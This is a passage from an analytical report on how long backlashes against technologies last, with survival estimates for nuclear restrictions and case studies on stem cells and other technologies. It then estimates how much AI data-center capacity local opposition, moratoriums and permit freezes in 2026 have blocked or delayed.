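| Japan | 2011 | Reactors stayed shut after Fukushima | 2015: first restart under new safety rules | 4 |
| South Korea | 2017 | Government began a phase-out | 2022: next government reversed it | 5 |
| Switzerland | 1990 | Voters approved a ten-year halt on new plants | 2000: halt expired | 10 |
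| Taiwan | 2016 | New government planned to close all plants by 2025 | 2026: referendum rejected the policy | 10 |
| Italy | 2011 | Voters rejected a return to nuclear power | 2026: parliament approved a return | 15 |
| Switzerland | 2011 | Government and parliament chose to phase out nuclear power | None yet | 15+ |
| Italy | 1987 | Referendum ended the nuclear programme | 2009: parliament approved a return | 22 |
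| Belgium | 2003 | Law required all seven reactors to close | 2025: parliament repealed the law | 22 |
| Germany | 2002 | Law banned new plants and limited the life of old ones | None yet | 23+ |
| Sweden | 1980 | Parliament set a phase-out after a referendum | 2010: parliament allowed replacement reactors | 30 |
| Denmark | 1985 | Parliament excluded nuclear power from energy plans | None yet | 40+ |
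| Austria | 1978 | Voters rejected a finished plant; parliament banned nuclear power | None yet | 47+ |

Switzerland's open spell is counted to November 2026, but those of Austria, Denmark and Germany are counted only to the end of 2025, so these three may be slightly longer than counted here.

Some of these dates are debatable. Switzerland's ban on new nuclear plants took effect only in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). Parliament has approved lifting it, but voters will decide on 28 February 2027 (Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*). Germany extended the lives of its reactors in 2010 and withdrew the extension after Fukushima, but its ban on new plants stayed in place, so the table lists the ban as one spell.

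According to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026), Taiwan's referendum directs the government to drop its phase-out policy but doesn't specify a reactor or a restart date. Counting the vote as the end of the spell may therefore date the end too early.

### Restrictions that haven't ended

The simplest estimate of a typical duration is the median of the nine spells that have ended. They lasted 3, 4, 5, 10, 10, 15, 22, 22 and 30 years, so the median is 10 years.

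That figure is too low because it leaves out Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland's current spell. Statisticians call these spells censored because they haven't ended, so only their minimum length is known. Longer restrictions are more likely to still be in force when someone counts them, so dropping the censored ones mostly removes long spells.

Treating the open spells as if they ended on the last date counted is a smaller mistake. It gives a median of 15 years for all 13 spells, but it counts Austria's ban as lasting only 47 years, when the ban may continue for decades more.

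Choosing famous examples causes the opposite error. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of cases in which people passed up a valuable technology, dates resistance to nuclear power from 1964, 1987 or 2011 "to Present". A list like this over-represents resistance that lasted. Few people outside Ukraine remember its three-year halt, and a forecaster who works from memory will probably miss other short spells of resistance.

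### A survival estimate

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, makes use of open spells without guessing when they will end. At each length at which a spell ended, it takes the number of spells known to have lasted at least that long (n) and the number that ended then (d). It multiplies together the shares that survived each step:

S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

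Here S is the estimated share of restrictions that last longer than a given number of years.

| Years | Spells that lasted this long | Ended | Share surviving this step | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 92% |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 85% |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 77% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 62% |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 54% |
| 22 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 36% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 24% |

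Eight spells lasted at least 15 years. Italy's second spell then ended, and Switzerland's left the count because it is still open and its final length is unknown, leaving six spells at 22 years. Switzerland's spell counts toward the estimate for the years it has been observed, but not as an ending.

The estimated median duration is 22 years, when the estimated share of restrictions still in force first falls below half. This is more than twice the median for restrictions that have already ended. Of the restrictions that outlast five years, an estimated 70% (54 divided by 77 in the table) also outlast 15, which gives an idea of how much longer an existing restriction might last.

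Some of the dates are debatable, but the median stays at 22 years if Switzerland's current spell starts in 2018, if Taiwan's is still open, or if Italy has had one 39-year spell instead of two. With only 13 cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for the median is wide. It starts at 5 or 10 years, depending on the formula, and extends beyond 30.

The method also assumes that open spells are as likely to end soon as others of the same age. Switzerland's spell could end within months, whereas Austria strengthened its ban in 1999 by adding it to the constitution.

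The spells aren't fully independent either. Four of the nine endings came between July 2022 and November 2026, when many governments were worried about energy supplies. South Korea's restriction was then five years old and Belgium's was 22. The date may have mattered more than the age of either restriction, so a survival table based on age alone could mislead a forecaster.

### Four end points

When people say a backlash is over, they may mean that a restriction has ended, public opinion has recovered, the first new project has started, or the market has returned to its baseline. These events can happen decades apart, as Italy shows.

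| End point | What has happened in Italy | Years after the 1987 referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion recovers | 55% support for new types of plant in June 2026, after an earlier recovery that Fukushima reversed | 39 |
| Law changes | 2009, undone by voters in 2011; again in 2026 | 22, then 39 |
| First new reactor project starts | Not yet | 39+ |
| Market regains its baseline | Not yet | 39+ |

Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018) collected polls on nuclear power from 1977 to 2016 for *The Fukushima Accident and Public Perceptions about Nuclear Power around the Globe*, and measured supporters as a share of everyone who gave an opinion. Across the countries with data, support fell after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with the largest typical drop after Chernobyl. Support recovered between Chernobyl and Fukushima. Italy had one of the steeper recoveries, but among the 11 countries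 with enough data it also had the largest falls after both accidents.

The 55% figure comes from ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The survey asked about "next-generation" plants, which probably attract more support than older designs would, so the figure may overstate the recovery.

The Senate gave the law final approval in September 2026 by 81 votes to 51. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law neither authorises a plant nor chooses a site. The law gives the government 12 months to write the detailed rules. A company must then find a site and the money, and ABC News reports industry estimates of €3 billion to €6 billion for one small 300-megawatt reactor. Michele Governatori, an adviser at the energy think tank ECCO, expects it to become clear under the new rules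 that private investors have little interest.

Italy once had four reactors and now has none. But it became one of Europe's largest buyers of nuclear power from neighbouring countries, so part of the lost activity moved abroad, and Italy's use of nuclear electricity fell by less than its production.

Other countries have had similar gaps. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that Belgium's parliament repealed the nuclear phase-out law in May 2025, but two more reactors closed later that year, leaving two of the original seven running. The government now wants to buy all seven from their owner, Engie, and build new ones. Talks stalled over the price, and The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the prime minister has drafted laws for a compulsory takeover.

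Japan had restarted only 14 of its 54 pre-accident reactors by the end of 2025, ten years after the end date in the table. In Sweden, no company had begun building a new reactor by then, 15 years after parliament allowed replacements.

A market can also regain its baseline because the baseline falls. Swedish companies closed four reactors between 2015 and 2020, mainly because low electricity prices made them unprofitable. The reactors might well have closed even if nobody had campaigned against nuclear power. An analyst who kept using the 1980 construction plans as a baseline would blame the old phase-out for a loss that the market would have caused anyway.

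### Germany's continuing costs

Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power settled the main political dispute, but reactors were still closing years later. About 250,000 people joined protests in the days and weeks after the Fukushima accident. The government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline, and by May it had decided to close those eight permanently and shut the other nine by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

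Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. According to Deschenes in *Out of phase*, they trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and limits on the grid. They ran the model with and without the closures and treated the difference as the effect of the phase-out.

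Coal plants and electricity imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power through 2019, the last year of the data. Jarvis and colleagues estimate the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. If that range applied every year from 2012 to 2019, the total would be €24 billion to €64 billion.

A simple before-and-after comparison would not show this cost. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in an earlier working paper with the same title, report that German coal plants produced roughly as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity more than doubled. Wholesale electricity prices fell by about 40%, and electricity exports rose. In the estimated baseline, however, coal output and prices were lower than they actually were, and exports were higher. The harm came largely from coal plants that kept running when nuclear power could have replaced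 them.

The estimate depends on the method. The working paper put the cost at $12 billion a year, well above the published range. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes an early version that attributed 1,100 extra deaths a year to the phase-out, which belongs with that higher estimate. The costs exclude the benefits of a lower accident risk and less radioactive waste, which Jarvis and colleagues conclude are smaller.

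In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people may not have known its costs, because deaths from air pollution are hard to trace to a particular power plant. Many supporters may also have cared more about avoiding a nuclear accident than the cost estimates reflect. Reopening reactors could reduce future pollution but not reverse the deaths that had already occurred.

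### A quick recovery in stem cell research

American research on human embryonic stem cells recovered before the restriction on its federal funding ended. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them involves destroying an embryo, which many people opposed on moral grounds. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing. Researchers could still create and study new lines with private or state money.

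Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, took the main papers on these cells published between 1998 and 2000 and counted how often later papers cited them each year, to measure how much research was building on that work. They made the same count for papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, which was another recent breakthrough but fell outside the new policy. By comparing changes in the two fields in the United States and abroad, they estimated how much American stem cell research would have grown without the limits.

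American output was 35% to 40% below that baseline after the policy began. The decline was concentrated in 2001–2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. President Barack Obama did not lift the limits until March 2009, so counting the time they were in force would have put the effect at more than seven years.

Researchers recovered by finding other money and partners. Scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely, and those who worked with colleagues abroad lost less than those who didn't. Universities such as Harvard raised money from private donors, and private funding was probably about as large as federal funding in the years after the decision. State money came too late to start the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to fund research projects, did so only in December 2005. Less prestigious universities recovered less, so the policy changed who did the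 research even after total output had improved.

Citations are an imperfect measure. They would miss a new line of research that didn't build on the original papers, and some are made mostly as a courtesy. The baseline is also only right if American scientists' interest in the two fields would otherwise have grown at similar rates. If they would have moved towards RNA interference anyway, the estimated loss is too large.

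The policy was milder than a nuclear phase-out because it restricted one source of funding and left the research legal. A biologist with a private grant could start an experiment within months, without waiting for parliament to change a law or for builders to finish a power station.

### Durations for the other technologies

The table lists these results alongside the durations for the other technologies. Except for the nuclear figure, each row covers one case or a few.

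| Technology | Restriction or withdrawal | Duration | What recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | National restrictions | Median of 22 years | A few countries restarted reactors; new building is rarer |
| Stem cell research | US limits on federal funding | Over 7 years | Output recovered in 2004–2007, before the limits ended |
| Genetically modified crops | EU halt on approvals | Over 5 years for imports, 11 for planting | Very little planting by 2026 |
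| Consumer drones | No restriction clearly caused the slowdown | Unknown | Hobby fleet stopped growing in 2017, probably through saturation |
| Police facial recognition | Virginia's ban on local police use | About 1 year | Police use became legal again under new rules |
| Consumer face recognition | Meta's withdrawal | Just under 3 years | Face matching returned for other purposes |
| Camera glasses | Gap between Google Glass and the first Ray-Ban model | Over 6 years | Sales passed 7 million pairs in 2025 |
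| AI chatbots | Italy's block on ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Programmers' output recovered, except among the newest users |

The shortest durations involve software, which a company or police force can switch back on without rebuilding anything. This fits the idea that physical assets make effects last longer, but the cases differ in other ways too. Italy's regulator intended its block to be temporary, while Austria's parliament intended its ban to last. Virginia's one-year ban is also not typical of facial recognition, since many American cities still have bans, and Ukraine's three-year halt is not typical of nuclear power.

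### What makes effects persist

A restriction can destroy what an industry needs to recover. When a country stops ordering reactors, its nuclear engineers retire or change jobs and its suppliers close or make something else. The developer of the next reactor then has to train people and find suppliers again, which raises the cost and makes investors less willing to fund the project. Closing a working reactor does more damage than refusing a new one, because the operator loses staff and permits and may start to dismantle the plant.

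Long construction times turn a short interruption into a much longer delay. South Korea's nuclear phase-out lasted five years, but it pushed back the planned completion of two reactors, Shin Hanul 3 and 4, by about ten years. When the government reversed the policy, the builders still needed a new construction permit and years of work to finish the reactors.

Laws and voting rules also keep a restriction in place after opinion has changed. In August 2025, most voters in a Taiwanese referendum supported restarting a nuclear plant, but turnout was only 29.53% and the proposal fell short of the minimum number of votes. The November 2026 vote coincided with local elections, and turnout rose to 62.79%. The proposal passed with about 62% support. The date of the vote therefore partly explains the different results.

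In Switzerland, opponents of lifting the ban on new nuclear plants needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum, and they say they collected more than 131,800. World Nuclear News reports that 53% of people in a 2024 online poll supported lifting the ban, so the result could be close. A small but organised group has already delayed the repeal by several months, though it can't necessarily keep the ban.

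Memories of an earlier accident may also make public opinion more fragile. Bauer and colleagues found that support for nuclear power tended to fall most after Fukushima in the countries where it had fallen most after Chernobyl, 25 years earlier. The correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the sample was only 11 countries.

### What ends them

Crises can make the drawbacks of a restriction more obvious. Ukraine lifted its halt on reactor construction in 1993, during a severe energy shortage. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Belgium began negotiating to keep two reactors open for another ten years, and its parliament repealed the whole nuclear phase-out in 2025. The invasion made dependence on imported gas look more dangerous, although nuclear power was no safer than before.

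A new use can also bring new supporters. Concern about climate change gave nuclear power a purpose that few people had considered in the 1970s, and Bauer and colleagues link the recovery in public opinion before Fukushima partly to nuclear power being presented as a green technology. Italy's government also cites growing demand for electricity, including from data centers, in its case for nuclear power. Meta similarly brought back face recognition for a new use, stopping scams.

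A new version of a technology lets politicians change course without asking the public to accept what it rejected. Italy's government is promoting small modular reactors, which companies would build largely in factories, instead of the large plants that voters turned down. The EU similarly loosened its rules in 2026 for some gene-edited plants but not for older genetically modified crops. This can reopen part of a market while the original product remains shut out. But small reactors have no commercial record at scale in Europe, so a country that waits for them may wait much longer than its law requires.

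These causes often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one ended a restriction. Restrictions also sometimes return after they end. Italy's parliament voted to return to nuclear power in July 2009, but voters overturned the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident and before any company had begun building a reactor.

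## Estimating the effect on AI data centers

Most restrictions on AI data centers are less than a year old, so it is too early to measure how long they last. The amount of construction that opponents have stopped is easier to estimate, although published totals for the United States range from $77 billion to more than $260 billion.

### What residents object to

Most complaints are about the data centers themselves, not the AI models they run. In *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, Levy (2026) describes residents who worry about higher electricity bills, dry wells, lost farmland, diesel generators and the constant hum of servers. Secrecy adds to the anger. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials knew about a proposed campus for a year before a public records request revealed it.

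Polls put opposition to local AI data centers at between 59% and about 70%. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported in August 2026 that 59% of Americans opposed them in their community. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* cites a Gallup figure of 70%. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, describes a June poll by the research service Heatmap Pro in which seven in ten respondents opposed a data center near their home. A survey nine months earlier had found the public roughly evenly divided.

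Only 8% of opponents live near a data center, according to a report covered by Fortune (2026), so most people who answer these polls have to imagine living near one. Councils hear from a more motivated group. In Matthews, North Carolina, the mayor said messages about one project ran "999 to one against". The project would have funded half the city's budget, but the developer withdrew it before a vote it would have lost unanimously.

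### The published tallies

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, publishes the best-known tally. It adds up the announced values of large projects that organised opponents have blocked or delayed. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives a total of $156 billion for 2025, though it also mentions $152 billion. Its *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in that quarter. The total fell by almost half in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

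Relae, another tracker, counts only projects that stopped. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, presumably a misprint for $271 billion, since the third quarter alone came to $64 billion.

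*Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) gives the highest figure for a single year, based on public records and financial information. *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (The News International, 2026) reports a much lower total from the research company STL Partners, along with a total for Europe. *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States* (Egan, 2026) gives a count by Industrial Info Resources, which tracks construction projects.

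| Who counted | Period | US projects | Value | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, via Egan | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | 31 cancelled, 17 delayed |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch, via TechSpot | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae, via McLaren | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |
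| Heatmap Pro, via Heatmap News | 2026, to early October | – | Over $260 billion | Cancelled |
| STL Partners, via The News International | Published by October 2026 | – | $77 billion | Delayed or cancelled |
| Industrial Info Resources, via Egan | Due to start in 2025–2027 | 186 | $97.7 billion | 132 cancelled, 54 on hold |

### Why the totals disagree

Some totals combine delays with cancellations. In Data Center Watch's first report, delays made up $46 billion of the $64 billion total, according to Exponent (2025). A project that opens three months late adds as much to such a total as an abandoned one. Adding up the quarters may also count a project twice if opponents delay it in one quarter and defeat it in another. Data Center Watch's two quarters for 2026 and Relae's third quarter add up to $262 billion, close to Heatmap's figure, but the match is probably a coincidence because the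 definitions differ.

The dollar values are also unreliable. Projects in Data Center Watch's 2025 total average $3.3 billion, while those in the Industrial Info Resources count average $0.5 billion. A few giant proposals can make up most of a year's total. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* valued 20 projects at $98 billion, or 63% of the eventual total for 2025. One developer may announce only the cost of the building, while another includes the chips, which usually cost more, or later phases that it might never build.

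Many cancelled projects were speculative from the start. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City whose developer had little more than a website with a contact button. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues think 311 gigawatts of this is for data centers that nobody will build.

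Projects often fail for several reasons at once. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* warned that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape". In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt data center after protests and petitions. The company blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction, but residents' complaints may have contributed to those changes. The Industrial Info Resources total doesn't separate projects that faced opposition from those that didn't.

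### Moratoriums from towns to states

The number of local moratoriums rose suddenly in mid-2026. Davis and Olson charted a count by the researcher Michael Bommarito, who found 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. Other trackers had much lower totals that spring. *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag* listed 37 active moratoriums in April, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, cited a count of more than 54 by May. Rapid growth explains part of the gap, but the trackers probably also used different definitions.

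Many of these moratoriums cover places where nobody was about to build. Four Indiana counties with no data centers passed them, and Knuhtsen and colleagues' forecast included no advanced projects there. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts in the whole state. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April, saying she would have signed it if it had exempted one project with strong local support.

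By then Data Center Watch had counted proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states. The pauses ranged from three months to four years, according to The Next Web. In Pennsylvania, Senator Katie Muth announced plans for a three-year pause, and a Minnesota bill would halt local permits until regulators report on energy and water use (S&P Global, 2026). A federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause construction nationwide, but few observers expect it to pass.

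New York went further in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for larger data centers by executive order, delaying nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in early August that governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to follow. But Texas had just begun an audit that held up projects there, and in October Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

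### Comparing the losses with the growth

The largest American technology companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centers, according to Fortune. Data Center Watch's $198 billion for the first half of the year equals 27% of that sum, but this doesn't mean opponents stopped 27% of the spending, because a developer spreads the cost of a campus over several years and many of these projects would never have gotten funding.

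Gigawatts are a better measure. SemiAnalysis, the research company where Knuhtsen and colleagues work, tracks sites through permits and satellite images. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast that developers will add more than 50 gigawatts worldwide in 2027, about as much as the world had at the end of 2024. More than 24 gigawatts of that is already at an advanced stage of construction. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 gigawatts, which would mean that almost nothing opens that year beyond what is already at that stage.

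SemiAnalysis also checked which American projects the moratoriums affect, and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported the result in October. Of about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums, only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, were likely to be late. Most of the other projects already had legal protection or wouldn't need the affected permit until the moratorium had expired.

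SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. If that forecast already leaves out the 2.3 gigawatts, the baseline is 40.3 gigawatts and the gross loss is 5.7%, or about three weeks of construction at the 2027 pace. If New York's delayed gigawatt is additional, the loss is 8%. Both percentages are probably too high for 2027, because some of the delayed projects may have been due in another year. But they leave out the Texas permit freeze and projects that councils refused outright.

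The figures depend heavily on SemiAnalysis, which sells its forecasts to investors and technology companies. Those customers want accurate forecasts, but SemiAnalysis doesn't publish its full data, so outsiders can't check which projects it dismissed as speculative.

### Tracing the blocked projects

Developers often withdraw before a formal vote, so that other counties can't cite a refusal. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that they then move to a friendlier place, submit a changed design or choose land outside city limits, where they need fewer approvals. Large companies hold land in several places for this purpose. This account makes high leakage plausible but doesn't measure how many projects moved.

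Individual cases provide little proof of the effect of backlash. According to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*, the city council in San Marcos, Texas, voted 5–2 in early 2026 against rezoning land for a $1.5 billion campus. In April the county approved a much larger project in the same area by another developer, Cloudburst. That project was not a replacement for the rejected campus, since Cloudburst had announced it in February 2025, but residents who opposed data centers in general still face having one nearby.

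In Prince William County, Virginia, a court struck down the zoning changes for a multibillion-dollar project, and the developers, QTS and Compass, abandoned it, according to the University of Florida. QTS has a giant site in Georgia, but that doesn't show the Virginia project moved there. In Montour County, Pennsylvania, officials refused to rezone more land for a data center expansion, but the refusal did not undo earlier approvals for Amazon's nearby site.

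Tallies miss some losses because nobody files a plan. New Brunswick, New Jersey, removed data centers from the permitted uses of a redevelopment area after a developer had only suggested building one. Around Edwardsville, Illinois, the developer Cloverleaf had surveyed sites and held early talks about permits before opposition left its plans uncertain. A baseline built from known projects also misses these losses, although projects at other sites may have made up for them.

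Leakage also depends on whether chips or sites with power are in shorter supply. If chips are the main limit, a company that loses one site can install the same chips at another, so total capacity hardly falls. Losing a site does reduce the total if sites with power are the main limit. Both are scarce. Grid connections can take seven to ten years in some cities, and several makers of electrical equipment have orders for the next three to four years. When a buyer drops out, the next one in line takes its place. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think chips could become the main limit in 2027 or 2028, which would make leakage more likely.

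These shortages also cause delays. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports that power and other constraints delay more projects than moratoriums do. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, repeats a widely quoted warning from the research company Sightline Climate about delays in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute it, saying that Sightline missed much of the construction under way. Even if Sightline is right, its estimate covers delays from many causes, so it can't be used to measure the backlash.

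### An estimate of net capacity lost

Projects that councils refuse or developers withdraw would mostly have opened in 2028 or later, because a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. At Relae's third-quarter pace, 64 projects would stop in a year. If they averaged 250 megawatts, the size of the Wake County proposal, they would total 16 gigawatts.

The next step is to estimate how much of that capacity developers would have built. Data centers account for about 357 gigawatts of the Texas requests, and subtracting the 311 gigawatts of phantom demand leaves 13% of the requested capacity. Projects that reach a council vote are probably more likely to be built than the average request, so the table also includes higher shares. The leakage figures are assumptions, because nobody has counted the projects that moved.

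| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity stopped in a year | 16 GW | 16 GW | 16 GW |
| Share that developers would have built | 13% | 30% | 50% |
| Gross loss | 2.1 GW | 4.8 GW | 8 GW |
| Leakage | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Net loss | 0.4 GW | 2.4 GW | 6.4 GW |
| Net loss as a share of 2028 additions | Under 1% | About 4% | About 10% |

The last row uses the forecast of 62.2 gigawatts of net American additions in 2028 from SemiAnalysis's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). The middle estimate of about 4% is the most reasonable starting point, but the average project size is uncertain. Relae's projects averaged $4 billion each, and Cloudburst's project costs more than $10 billion for 1.2 gigawatts. If Relae's projects cost $10 billion per 1.2 gigawatts, they would average nearly 500 megawatts, which would almost double every loss in the table.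 Without that increase, even the high case would leave 2028 additions almost 50% above the 2027 forecast.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico for the software company Oracle, is among the largest projects that opposition has helped delay. It was originally due to be operating by the end of 2026, but SemiAnalysis now expects its first power in 2029.

The project's power supply caused much of the trouble. Its developers planned two gas-fired power plants and asked for nitrogen oxide limits of 248.9 and 249.97 tons a year, just below the 250 tons at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, so they doubted that the limits were enforceable. In March 2026 they postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developers' plans to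 change the application.

In April the developers replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal staff objected that the pipeline company lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office. In May federal regulators began a full review of the route.

Opponents slowed the permits, and some groups intervened in the pipeline case, but the missing pipeline would have delayed the campus even without the 7,155 comments. The emissions problem was also a real legal obstacle. Attributing the whole delay to opposition would greatly exaggerate its effect. A tally that did so would add $165 billion for this project alone, more than Data Center Watch counted in all of 2025.

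### The Texas freeze

Texas matters more than any other state because SemiAnalysis expects it to provide close to 30% of American additions in 2028. In early August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid. He later claimed to have halted up to 1,800 projects (Moran, 2026, *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt*). Many were probably speculative, given how much phantom demand the grid operator faced.

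On 21 September the state's environmental regulator also stopped issuing permits to data centers. This affected projects that planned to generate their own power, a common way to avoid the long wait for a grid connection. The grid operator aims to finish its audit by 10 December, but permits won't automatically resume when it does.

The length of the freeze determines how much capacity is late. Suppose half of the roughly 18 gigawatts due in Texas in 2028 still needs a permit, the projects would have opened evenly through the year, and each slips by as long as the freeze lasts:

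| Length of freeze | Capacity that slips into 2029 | Share of US additions in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 2 GW | About 4% |
| 8 months | 6 GW | About 10% |
| 12 months | 9 GW | About 14% |

This would be a delay rather than a lasting loss, and some developers could make up the time. Only part of the delay would count as an effect of the backlash. Abbott was running for re-election as Texans turned against data centers, but the grid operator also needed to remove speculative requests to plan for real ones.

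### The November votes

Candidates from both parties promised tighter rules on data centers before the elections on 3 November. Barkin and colleagues examined ten races for governor in states with large construction plans for 2028. Nine of the 20 main candidates wanted to pause new construction, and the other 11 wanted to attach conditions. States with about 30 gigawatts of planned 2028 capacity would have a governor who favoured a pause if the more restrictive candidate won every race, compared with 5.7 gigawatts if the less restrictive candidate did. Both totals measure capacity at risk, and a pause may block less than that because many projects would already have their permits.

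Planetizen, the planning news site that published McLaren's article, reported that Texas, Ohio and Georgia changed party control. It also reported that local data centers had mixed effects on the vote in rural counties. If the change in Texas includes the governor's office, a long freeze is more likely. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a moratorium until the legislature passed new protections. The legislature's regular session runs from January to the end of May 2027. After the elections, some leading Democrats in the US House also called for a national moratorium on new data centers.

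A change of party doesn't prove that voters were reacting to data centers. In Ohio, for example, both candidates for governor favoured a pause, so voters couldn't choose between them on that issue.

### Concessions and lawsuits

Developers are offering more to win approval. Barkin and colleagues describe companies that pay for grid upgrades or offer credits towards household electricity bills, and note that Amazon and Google have begun to drop the secrecy agreements that anger residents. These concessions make projects more expensive but don't necessarily reduce their number. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) warned that developers' costs would also rise if they built further from cities or supplied their own power. Counting gigawatts captures this effect only if the extra cost makes a company build less.

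The pressure may also change who builds data centers. Maxx Kossof of the Missner Group, a developer in Chicago, told Levy that some developers were considering selling their sites once they had secured power, because they might still lose the zoning fight.

Opponents and developers of data centers are both going to court. Residents and a battlefield preservation group brought the lawsuits that defeated the Prince William County project, and the county spent more than $1.7 million defending it. Developers are now suing to overturn refusals and have won some early victories, according to TechRadar. If they keep winning, some cancellations in the 2026 tallies will turn out to be delays. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that community opposition and local moratoriums could delay its projects.

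### Isolated bottlenecks or an early limit

Davis and Olson conclude that local opposition has created isolated bottlenecks without stopping the wider boom. About three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the 20 leading states in 2027 is already under construction, which supports their conclusion. The think tank Brookings notes that most places have proposed temporary pauses, and only a few have introduced longer bans. A six-month pause has little effect on a developer who doesn't need the permit until next year.

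The opposite view is that opponents are only beginning to impose a lasting limit. Gearino (2026), in *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, argues that forecasts and opposition can't both keep climbing. Opponents now have 843 groups in 49 states, and state restrictions leave developers fewer places to build. An Ohio group has also tried to force a vote on a constitutional ban on data centers above 25 megawatts, and such a ban would be much harder to reverse than a one-year pause.

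Moving abroad may not be easy either. STL Partners estimates that opposition has disrupted $42 billion of projects in Europe. Scotland has frozen planning permission for the largest new data centers, and Denmark has approved a law that could put them last in line for electricity. In South Korea, officials in Seoul have said that proposed sites will need the consent of most residents within 200 metres.

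The 2027 figures can't settle the disagreement because they reflect decisions that companies made years earlier, just as American reactors kept opening long after orders collapsed. Construction starts are closer to the decision to build, and they were still rising steeply in October 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*. That favours the view that the bottlenecks are isolated. But many of those sites probably won approval before the surge in moratoriums in June, so starts in 2027 will be a better test of whether developers are running out of places to build.

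## Estimating the effect on AI users, sales and law

Developers build data centers because they expect customers to pay to use their models. Opponents could therefore shrink frontier AI without blocking construction if enough users left, lawsuits ruined the companies, or a government restricted what developers may train.

### Opinion against behaviour

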